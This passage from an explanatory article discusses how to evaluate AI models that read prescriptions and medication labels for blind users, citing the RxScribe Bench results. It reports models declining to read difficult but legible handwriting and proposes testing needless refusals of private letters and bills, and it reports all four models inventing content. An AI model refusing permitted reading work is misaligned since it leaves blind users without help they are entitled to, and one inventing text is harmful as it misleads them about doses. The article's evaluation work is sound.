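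Many tests also consist mostly of clean scans of modern, standardised documents, according to *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents. Better scores on these tests may partly reflect skill at predicting likely text, which doesn't help an assistant read a smudged strength on a medication label.

*RxScribe Bench* (2026) comes closer to what blind users need. It tested four recent models on 200 real outpatient prescriptions from India, with three runs each. It scored whether they read the text correctly, avoided inventing content, and attempted legible text, and how well they handled difficult handwriting. All four models invented content, and all scored 20 to 29 points lower on the table of medicines than on the rest of the sheet. They also declined to read difficult but readable handwriting more often than clear handwriting, and the benchmark counts those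 blanks as missed content rather than caution.

Its results show why a single score would mislead. Muse Spark 1.2 invented the least but also attempted the least. GPT-5.6 was the most accurate reader, while Gemini 3.1 Pro attempted the most hard fields but changed its answers most from run to run. Testers should report accuracy both on the fields an assistant attempted and on all the fields the user asked for. An assistant that answers 60 of 100 legible fields and gets 57 right scores 95% on the first measure and 57% on the second.

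These were doctors' prescriptions, so the scores don't apply to pharmacy labels or show how the models would handle a blind person's photo of a curved bottle. An evaluation for blind users needs photos they took themselves, including badly framed ones. It also needs ordinary private letters and bills, with invented names and account numbers, to test whether models needlessly refuse to read them.

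The test would have to be large, because an assistant that reads 300 medication strengths without a mistake could still have a true error rate as high as about 1%. Counting all eight fields on each label would give a larger total but wouldn't make the estimate for strengths more precise.

A fixed set of photos also can't show whether camera guidance works. To test that, researchers would have to ask blind participants to hold a real bottle, follow the instructions and take the next picture, then record how long it takes and whether they end up with the right dose. Tests with blind participants are rare in the related field of navigation aids. Of the 22 systems that Zandi and colleagues compared, only five reported tests with people confirmed to be blind or to have low vision, and 21 of the 82 participants in those five studies were sighted people in blindfolds.
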